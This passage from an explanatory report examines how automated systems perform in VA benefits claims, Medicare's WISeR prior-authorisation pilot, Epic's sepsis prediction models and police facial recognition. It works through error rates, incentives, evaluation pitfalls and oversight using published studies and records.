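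The VA also complained that VA OIG had not explained why blood-pressure claims were "more prone to error". VA OIG answered that it had never concluded they were. It didn't publish how the nine payment errors were split between its two samples, but the estimate of 418 fits its sample weights only if five came from the blood-pressure sample and four from the other. The resulting error rates, 6 and 5 per cent, are not meaningfully different in samples this small.

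In March 2025, the month VA OIG first presented its findings, the VA removed the requirement for a long explanation from its manual. This eliminated one of the most common defects without changing the software. VA OIG agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify cases that need a longer one. The VA has promised to fix the evidence lists, favourable findings and summary sheets on a new platform, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

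VA OIG closed two of its three recommendations on 8 July 2026, after the VA revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers about the plan it gave Congress. The OIG lists the third, which is to repair the automated decisions, as open.

### A calculator with no record of its old rules

The VA had a more direct failure in a tool for calculating special monthly compensation, which severely disabled veterans can receive on top of their ordinary benefit. The rules are so complicated that staff must use a calculator. Until 2024 they could choose between one on the department's internal website, released in 2011, and a newer one built into the claims software, which filled in the payment codes for them.

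After a tip-off in November 2023, the inspector general tested the newer calculator on made-up cases (VA OIG, *VBA’s Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System*, 2025). For a veteran with very poor vision in one eye and only light perception in the other, the calculator showed no entitlement, which would have been an underpayment of $1,153.65 a month. Errors on other combinations of disabilities would have underpaid veterans by up to $4,170.59 a month, and one error would have overpaid by $373.18. Sometimes the calculator returned only an error message.

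The VA disabled the newer calculator in October 2024, eleven months after the tip-off, and told staff to use the older one. The older calculator gave the right answer in every case VA OIG tested, so the VA had a working fallback. This was partly luck, because the VA had kept the older calculator for staff who preferred its format.

Finding the harm was much harder than stopping it. The VA had converted the newer calculator's rules to a new version in 2023, and the old version was no longer available for comparison, so officials couldn't say what had caused the errors or when they began. VA OIG also couldn't tell which calculator staff had used for a given veteran without opening that person's file. It did not identify any underpaid veterans or estimate how many there were. Staff may have caught some errors, since most of these decisions needed a second signature.

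VA OIG chose its test cases by judgement, so the results don't show how often the calculator was wrong overall. By May 2026, VA OIG was satisfied that the VA had a plan for further testing, but the recommendation to correct the known errors was still open.

### When staff override the software

The VA's claims system displays a warning when, for instance, a veteran appears to be receiving two payments for the same symptom, and staff can override it if they give a reason.

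VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated from a sample of 244 overrides that staff made about 50,800 between April and September 2024. About 9,900 of these were unwarranted or poorly justified. In roughly 4,700 of the 9,900, staff were right to override but gave an inadequate written reason. The other 5,200 or so, about one in ten of all overrides, were unwarranted.

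Staff were right to override the software nine times out of ten, so a rule that made overriding harder could easily do more damage than the bad overrides. The errors were concentrated in two kinds of warning, those about paying twice for one symptom and those about calling veterans back for unnecessary medical examinations. In one case, an employee wrongly ordered a new examination and kept a temporary 100 per cent disability rating in place, which cost about $16,000 in overpaid benefits.

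The VA reviewed overrides of the tool that suggests disability ratings and judged about 64 per cent accurate, while VA OIG found all 24 in its sample warranted. If the true rate were 64 per cent, a random sample of 24 would contain only accurate overrides about once in 45,000 samples. The VA and VA OIG must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

Local quality teams used to review overrides and give staff feedback. The VA dropped the review procedure in 2019, partly because most overrides had turned out to be correct, and removed the teams' duty to review them in 2020. One office still had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. Some staff told VA OIG that they assumed they were doing overrides properly because they had heard nothing.

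The VA accepted all five of VA OIG's recommendations and plans to resume the reviews. The reviews will still miss cases in which a person accepts a mistaken warning, because those cases do not generate an override. Finding them would require sampling decisions in which staff followed the software's suggestion.

### Did automation cause the rise in evidence errors?

The VA must help veterans gather the evidence for their claims. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) linked a large rise in failures of this duty to a tool called Automated Decision Support. The tool collects medical records, scans them for keywords and data, and writes a summary for the person who decides the claim. It can also order a medical examination if the evidence seems insufficient.

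According to the investigation, the VA counted about 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal year 2021, before it introduced the tool in December 2021, and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was "no evidence" that the tool was causing errors, and attributed the rise to a fourfold increase since 2020 in the number of veterans asking for a higher-level review, in which a more senior official reexamines the claim.

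The number of reviews matters because the VA counts these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision. Annual reviews rose from 115,835 in 2021 to 283,975 in 2025, about two and a half times as many. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by the law firm CCK Law, takes these totals from the VA's own reports.

Volume alone is not a full explanation, however. Reviewers sent back about 23 per cent of decisions in 2021 and 35 per cent in 2026, roughly one and a half times the earlier share. If all the counted errors came from these reviews, the total breaks down as:

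Errors = reviews × share sent back × errors per returned decision

In 2021 this gives about 2.5 errors per returned decision. If that ratio stayed the same, 329,000 errors in 2026 would imply about 376,000 reviews, a third more than in 2025. Reviews had grown by nearly that much the year before. By this rough estimate, the number of reviews more than tripled and the share sent back rose by half, which together produce the fivefold increase. Slaven is probably right about most of the rise, but he did not address the growing share when the reporters asked him about it.

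That share isn't clear evidence against the tool either. By April 2026 the VA was using it on about 50,000 claims a month. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports 1,418,000 completed disability claims between October and late March, or around 250,000 a month, so the tool was handling roughly one claim in five. If reviewers still sent back 23 per cent of the other claims, and veterans challenged both kinds equally often, reviewers would have had to send back about 83 per cent of the claims the tool handled to bring the average up to 35 per cent.

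The share of reviews that ended in a grant was already rising before the tool existed. According to CCK Law, it rose from 14.5 per cent in 2019 to 17.9 per cent in 2021 and 24.2 per cent in 2025. That is about 1.7 percentage points a year before the tool and 1.6 after it, although the review process was new in 2019 and its first years may not be typical.

The VA's rush to reduce its backlog is another possible cause. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* quotes an appeals board employee who was seeing more cases with "very basic errors" during that push. MeriTalk reports that the VA says its accuracy has improved to 94.02 per cent, the best in two years. That figure comes from a sample of all decisions, including approvals, so it can rise while the decisions that veterans challenge get worse.

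The tool has contributed to some errors. KSL described a 2025 appeal in which the board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's medical records. The VA had refused the veteran's asthma claim without arranging an examination. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important evidence. But the published statistics don't separate human errors from automated ones. The VA could largely settle the question by comparing how often reviewers send back claims for the same medical condition with and without the tool. The VA would be wise to do this soon, because it plans to use the tool on 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027.

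The VA also expects generative AI to help with preliminary decisions on disability claims, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Generative AI is less predictable than the software used for survivor claims, where investigators could trace a repeated mistake to a written rule.

### Medicare pays contractors for refusals

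Medicare is testing AI review through a program called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Traditional Medicare used to pay for most treatment without approving it first. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either request approval for 13 kinds of service or risk a review after treatment and before payment. Six companies, one for each state, use machine learning to help assess the requests.

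The programme responds to a real problem. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by KFF, a health research organisation, which found that Medicare's average spending on each skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of spending on the services WISeR covers. The other services include spinal injections for pain and implants for incontinence. WISeR exempts emergency treatment and any care that would be dangerous to delay.

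The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The share can be as much as 20 per cent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group (Fierce Healthcare, *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*). Medicare does not pay the companies for refusals that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. It also adjusts payments for speed and accuracy, but records obtained by EFF show that a low score reduces a company's payment by only 5 to 10 per cent.

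If a company refuses a $10,000 procedure, its full 20 per cent share of the savings is $2,000, and a low quality score reduces that to no less than $1,800. It would have earned no share of savings if it had approved the request. A wrongful refusal is therefore profitable unless someone appeals, which is hard for patients in pain. Medicare could weaken this incentive by paying a fixed fee for each review, whatever the outcome. Alternatively, it could keep the present system but deduct much more for refusals that independent auditors find to be wrong.

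### The clinician's role

Medicare's main defence is that a licensed clinician, not software, must make any final decision to refuse payment, using Medicare's existing coverage rules. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme.

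If that is how all six companies work, the software resembles the VA's system for survivors, which can approve claims but not deny them. But the VA sends the remaining claims to public employees who have no stake in the outcome, while WISeR sends them to clinicians who work for a company that profits from refusals and who may also be prone to automation bias. How much protection these clinicians offer depends on how long they spend on each request and how often they disagree with the software. Medicare has published neither figure, as far as the accounts of the programme show.

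### What the records reveal

EFF sued in March 2026 for documents about WISeR and released about 1,000 pages in September. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

The first batch of data shows that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. These numbers don't measure how many refusals were wrong. Some requests may have lacked the right paperwork, and PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that approvals are expected to increase as doctors learn what to submit.

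The share of appeals that succeed would provide some evidence, but neither EFF's summary nor the press reports give it. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that appeals can take weeks. Even a published success rate would leave out the patients who gave up.

Delays are easier to document. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer interviewed in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, traveled ten hours for a single spinal injection because he did not know he now needed approval. PYMNTS traces some of the delays to a faulty web portal in Ohio and mismatched billing in Arizona, problems that better AI would not have fixed.

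Medicare had launched the programme only six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Since Medicare would not postpone the launch, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a good fallback because it would reduce Medicare's savings rather than harm patients. Some problems evidently remained, as EFF published complaints from March about waits of over six weeks.

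Within three months, Medicare had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct their performance, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that Medicare later ordered Virtix to submit such a plan for missing its deadlines, so it was evidently monitoring speed. EFF had also asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, but its list of the main documents released so far does not mention any.

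The GAO concluded in May that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. More than 60 members of Congress have since asked Medicare to end it by 31 December 2026. Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare office responsible, told CBS News that the programme's aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

### Less treatment, but which treatment?

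The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a study by health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the change in treatment in the six states with the change elsewhere, which removes nationwide trends. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level, and the other services fell by 19.5 per cent.

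These drops include patients whose doctors never sent a request, perhaps because the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble. No count of refusals or appeals includes them, so a company could have an excellent accuracy score while people went without treatment they needed.

Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare could begin to find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of requests, both approved and refused, without knowing what the company had decided. It would also need to follow patients who would probably have had treatment under the old system but never made a request. WISeR is due to run for six years, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services Medicare might add.

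## Hospital sepsis alerts

A sepsis alert only prompts a nurse or doctor to look at a patient, whereas the VA's survivor software can grant a claim by itself. The alert is therefore useful only if it is right fairly often and arrives before the nurse or doctor has noticed the problem.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, such as the kidneys or lungs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors give antibiotics and fluids as early as they can. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research associating each hour of delay with 4 per cent higher mortality. But early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis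 until later.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use for their patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version is a simple machine-learning model, a penalised logistic regression, and works as follows:

1. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software reads data that staff have already entered, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines.
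2. It multiplies each item by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic estimated the weights from past patients at three health organisations, using a penalty that keeps them small so that the model does not learn quirks of those patients.
3. It converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.
4. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, staff receive an alert.

Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but produces more false alarms.

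### Eight patients for each true case

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out patients on units with live alerts, so their results describe the scores and not how staff responded. Their published totals give this breakdown:

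| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33 per cent

Positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12 per cent

Patients examined per true case = 6,971 ÷ 843 = about 8

The low base rate explains much of this. Only 7 per cent of stays involved sepsis, so a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent produced far more false alerts than true ones. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have needed to be about 2.3 per cent.

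Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients promptly, which weakens the case for examining eight patients to find one with a deadly illness. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic had reported much better accuracy, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

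Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted. In effect, it had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, whereas a hospital mainly wants help with the cases doctors would recognise too late.

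The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, 7.6 per cent of its alerts were right, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

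So many false alarms can lead to *alert fatigue*, in which staff who keep finding nothing wrong start to dismiss every alert, including the true ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, though it attributes this partly to workload. Alert fatigue is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but a hospital could have both.

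### When the alert follows the doctor

A model can do well in evaluations by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so prescribing them could raise a patient's score. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

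| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of stays, so the alerts in the last row were about as accurate as picking patients at random. That row describes the usual situation, because in 85 per cent of septic stays a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

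The last test is harsh because any model would do worse early in a stay, when fewer results are available, and because a doctor may order fluids or a lactate test without having sepsis in mind. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. The model could help patients even if Kamran and colleagues are right, since an alert might persuade a doctor to start a treatment that he or she was only considering. But it would be less valuable than a model that finds patients nobody is worried about.

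### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, replacing the billing codes with clinical criteria. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals had adopted it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

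*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The study set each system's threshold at the level where the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
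| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and largely fixed the timing problem. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when calculated only from scores recorded before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, and the median true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that suspicion, depending on the site.

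Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct because its false-alarm rate was four times as high. Alert thresholds also varied widely. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many more septic patients.

The 60 per cent figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour unless a count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of septic patients. Catching 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent means catching about 42 per cent of all septic patients.

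Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence what they did. The AUROC across 198,494 visits was 0.89, but two-thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and almost never had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Healthy visitors are easy to rank below very sick ones, and doing so raises the overall AUROC without helping a ward nurse choose among patients who are all ill.

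At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of visits and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to examine about nine flagged patients to find each one who had sepsis. Sensitivity was far higher than in the 2021 test, with a similar amount of work per case, although the hospitals and the definition of sepsis were different.

The number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The broadest, which researchers use most, requires a clinician to have ordered both antibiotics and a culture. A septic patient whom nobody treated therefore counts as not septic, and an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. If clinicians see the alerts, an alert may also prompt the orders that later classify the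 patient as septic, which makes the alert look correct.

Most of these figures also count each patient only once, however many alerts the patient sets off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint covering 31,951 stays, compared this method with judging every score separately. Judging each score lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5 to 4 per cent, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting each patient once suits a hospital that puts patients on a watch list for the whole stay, but the per-score figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert experiences. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the interruptions, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts were still false.

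### Do the alerts save lives?

Neither 2026 evaluation of Epic's model tested whether using it reduces deaths. The most encouraging results come from two other machine-learning systems, TREWS (developed at Johns Hopkins University) and COMPOSER (University of California San Diego).

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over 469,419 visits in five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those. The figure for Epic's first model was 12 per cent, but the comparison is imperfect because the clinicians' own judgement determined which TREWS alerts counted as correct. The designers had also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

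The TREWS researchers reported lower mortality among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert took longer to confirm. But clinicians may respond fastest to patients with obvious symptoms or during well-staffed shifts, and those patients could do better for either reason. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but this can only account for differences that appear in the records. Because every patient in the comparison had set off an alert, it shows the possible benefit of responding quickly, not of installing the system.

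*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 septic patients treated in two emergency departments before or after the COMPOSER model began alerting nurses. Sepsis deaths fell by 17 per cent in relative terms, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. The alerts may not account for the whole fall, because the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when COVID-19 and its treatment were changing quickly, and because hospitals often retrain staff when they introduce an alert.

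Before-and-after studies can also give misleading results if the mix of patients being diagnosed changes. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. It then installs an alert, and its doctors, now more watchful, diagnose another 50 patients with mild sepsis, two of whom die. Mortality falls from 20 per cent to under 15 per cent, even though the alert saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this possibility about the one study linking Epic's model to better survival, which relied on billing codes and found 44 per cent lower odds of death after a hospital introduced the alert.

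Random allocation avoids most of these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies had examined outcomes for patients or changes in their care. One of the three, a trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68 per cent of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent without it.

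Fairly good evidence shows that an alert can speed up treatment. Alerts could plausibly also reduce deaths, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and Epic's model may not have it, because the model differs from TREWS and COMPOSER and is often installed with less local support. A health system could test this by turning on the alerts ward by ward in random order and comparing deaths among all patients, so that changes in diagnosis don't distort the result.

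### Michigan switches its alerts off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, and compared a typical day three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case with one three weeks after. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

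The cancellations explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to just 14 per cent. The rest must have come from sicker patients, many of them with COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when the model was developed.

This was drift in the data, but nobody measured whether the alerts had become less accurate. Some alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Even those could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

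Michigan's safeguard was that nurses could report a problem to people with the authority to turn off the alerts, who did so within weeks. Doctors and nurses could then look for sepsis themselves, provided they had kept the skill. But complaints reveal only some kinds of drift. If the pandemic had made the model miss cases instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and nobody would have had a reason to complain.

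Epic's software kept calculating scores in the background during the pause, and Kamran and colleagues later used those from the rest of 2020. Michigan had resumed alerts from the original model by the time it installed the second version in late 2024, despite what its own researchers had found.

### Who has to check the software

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four conditions for the exemption. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

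The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most of the existing policy remains. But JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a passage in which automation bias and the urgency of a decision could count against an exemption. The FDA still lists time-critical alarms, including those for sepsis, as devices, according to the training organisation CITI Program, so a developer would be unwise to assume that its sepsis alert is exempt.

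The position could also change quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable and the agency can revise it at any time. The agency made this revision without public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which sorts patients into four levels of risk. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in an external test. None of the patients in the lowest group died in hospital, compared with 18.2 per cent of those in the highest.

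Whether an alert counts as a device also determines who must monitor it for faults after its release. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals have reporting duties as well. Exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after release, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Monitoring is then left to the hospital and may not happen at all.

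Reporting rules for devices might not reveal drift either. When an alert fails to go off, the record shows a late diagnosis, and few people would think to report that as a software malfunction. Hospitals can more easily detect the pattern because they have both the scores and the diagnoses. But Wong and colleagues say in their study of the second version that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

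A hospital could use its own records to repeat the four-way count from the 2021 test every few months. It can also track the daily share of patients with an alert, without waiting to learn who had sepsis. If that share fell suddenly, the hospital would have reason to check for missed cases, which nurses' complaints would not reveal.

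## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use facial recognition to identify unknown people in images, often from a shop's security camera. The software only suggests possible matches, but a detective who trusts a false match may arrest someone who was nowhere near the crime.

Detroit police have wrongly arrested at least three people after false facial recognition matches. In Britain, police chiefs learned in 2024 that their national facial recognition search software was biased. They chose a stricter setting, then abandoned it within weeks because it produced fewer leads.

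### From a photograph to a list of suspects

Face-matching systems are learned models. A search after a crime runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural network converts the face into a set of numbers, as The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* explains. Two photographs of the same person should give similar numbers.
2. The software compares these numbers with those for every picture in a database, such as custody photographs, and gives each picture a similarity score.
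3. It ranks the pictures and returns the best ones, up to a maximum number.
4. If the police have set a threshold, it leaves out any picture that scores below it.
5. An officer looks through the candidates and decides whether any of them could be the person in the image.

Without a similarity threshold, the software returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong. Setting a threshold allows it to return no candidates, but a high threshold also removes some true matches.

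The number of false matches depends on the size of the database as well as the quality of the software. Suppose a comparison between two different people has a probability *f* of scoring above the threshold. A search through *N* pictures of other people makes *N* such comparisons, and adding up their probabilities gives:

Expected false matches = N × f

If the software searches 10 million faces with a false-match rate of one in a million, it will return ten wrong people on average, whether or not the culprit is also on the list. They will be the people out of 10 million whose faces most resemble the culprit's, so an officer may find it hard to rule them out by eye.

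### Two arrests in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for allegedly stealing watches, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that a face search had picked out his driving-licence photograph as a likely match. In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking, but neither she nor Williams had committed the crime they were arrested for.

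Police had several chances to catch these errors before making an arrest:

- The examiner who ran the search could have told the detective how reliable it was.
- The detective could have looked for evidence that did not come from the search, such as where the suspect had been at the time. In Woodruff's case, asking the victim whether the robber was pregnant would have been a good start.
- The officers could have declined to hold a photo line-up until they had such evidence.
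- The magistrate could have refused a warrant. But Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had left important facts out of the application, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the civil-liberties group that represented him.

The line-up was probably the most damaging step, because it made weak evidence look strong. A line-up normally tests a suspicion that arose in some other way, but here the software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the thief's. A witness looking for the closest resemblance was therefore likely to choose him too, guilty or not. The person who picked him out had seen only the security footage. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and blames it for every wrongful arrest of this kind in the city.

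According to the ACLU, Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when police arrested Williams. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* notes that the department changed its rules on face searches and line-ups after Woodruff's arrest, three years after the first error.

### The 2024 settlement

In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted new limits. According to the ACLU of Michigan, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold such a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime. Examiners must disclose anything that made a search less reliable, and officers must receive training.

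The limit on line-ups matters more than the ban on arrests based solely on a match. If the settlement had contained only the ban, a detective could have got round it by showing the witness six photographs, including one of the person matched. The remaining weakness is that someone has to judge how much independent evidence is enough. The fact that a suspect lives near the shop, for example, would be weak evidence.

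The department must also review every case since 22 February 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up, police must tell the prosecutor, who may then tell the defence (ACLU, 2024). The court dismissed the case, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, on 28 June 2024 but can enforce the agreement for four years (Acker and O'Hara, 2023).

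There is little public evidence so far on how well the new rules have worked. The review could provide some by showing how many earlier arrests depended on a face match, but it would not count people whom police questioned without a warrant.

The United States has no official national count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. Known cases come mainly from lawsuits and journalists, and they can take years to reach the incident databases, as the 2021 Maryland arrest did. Any total for 2025 or 2026 would therefore be a minimum, and probably well below the true number. It would also miss people who never found out that a face search had led police to them.

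### How the UK software treats different groups

British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec supplies the software. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute.

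The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the database contained another picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. The table shows how often the software found the right person in the first group of searches and how often it returned at least one wrong person in the second.

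| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

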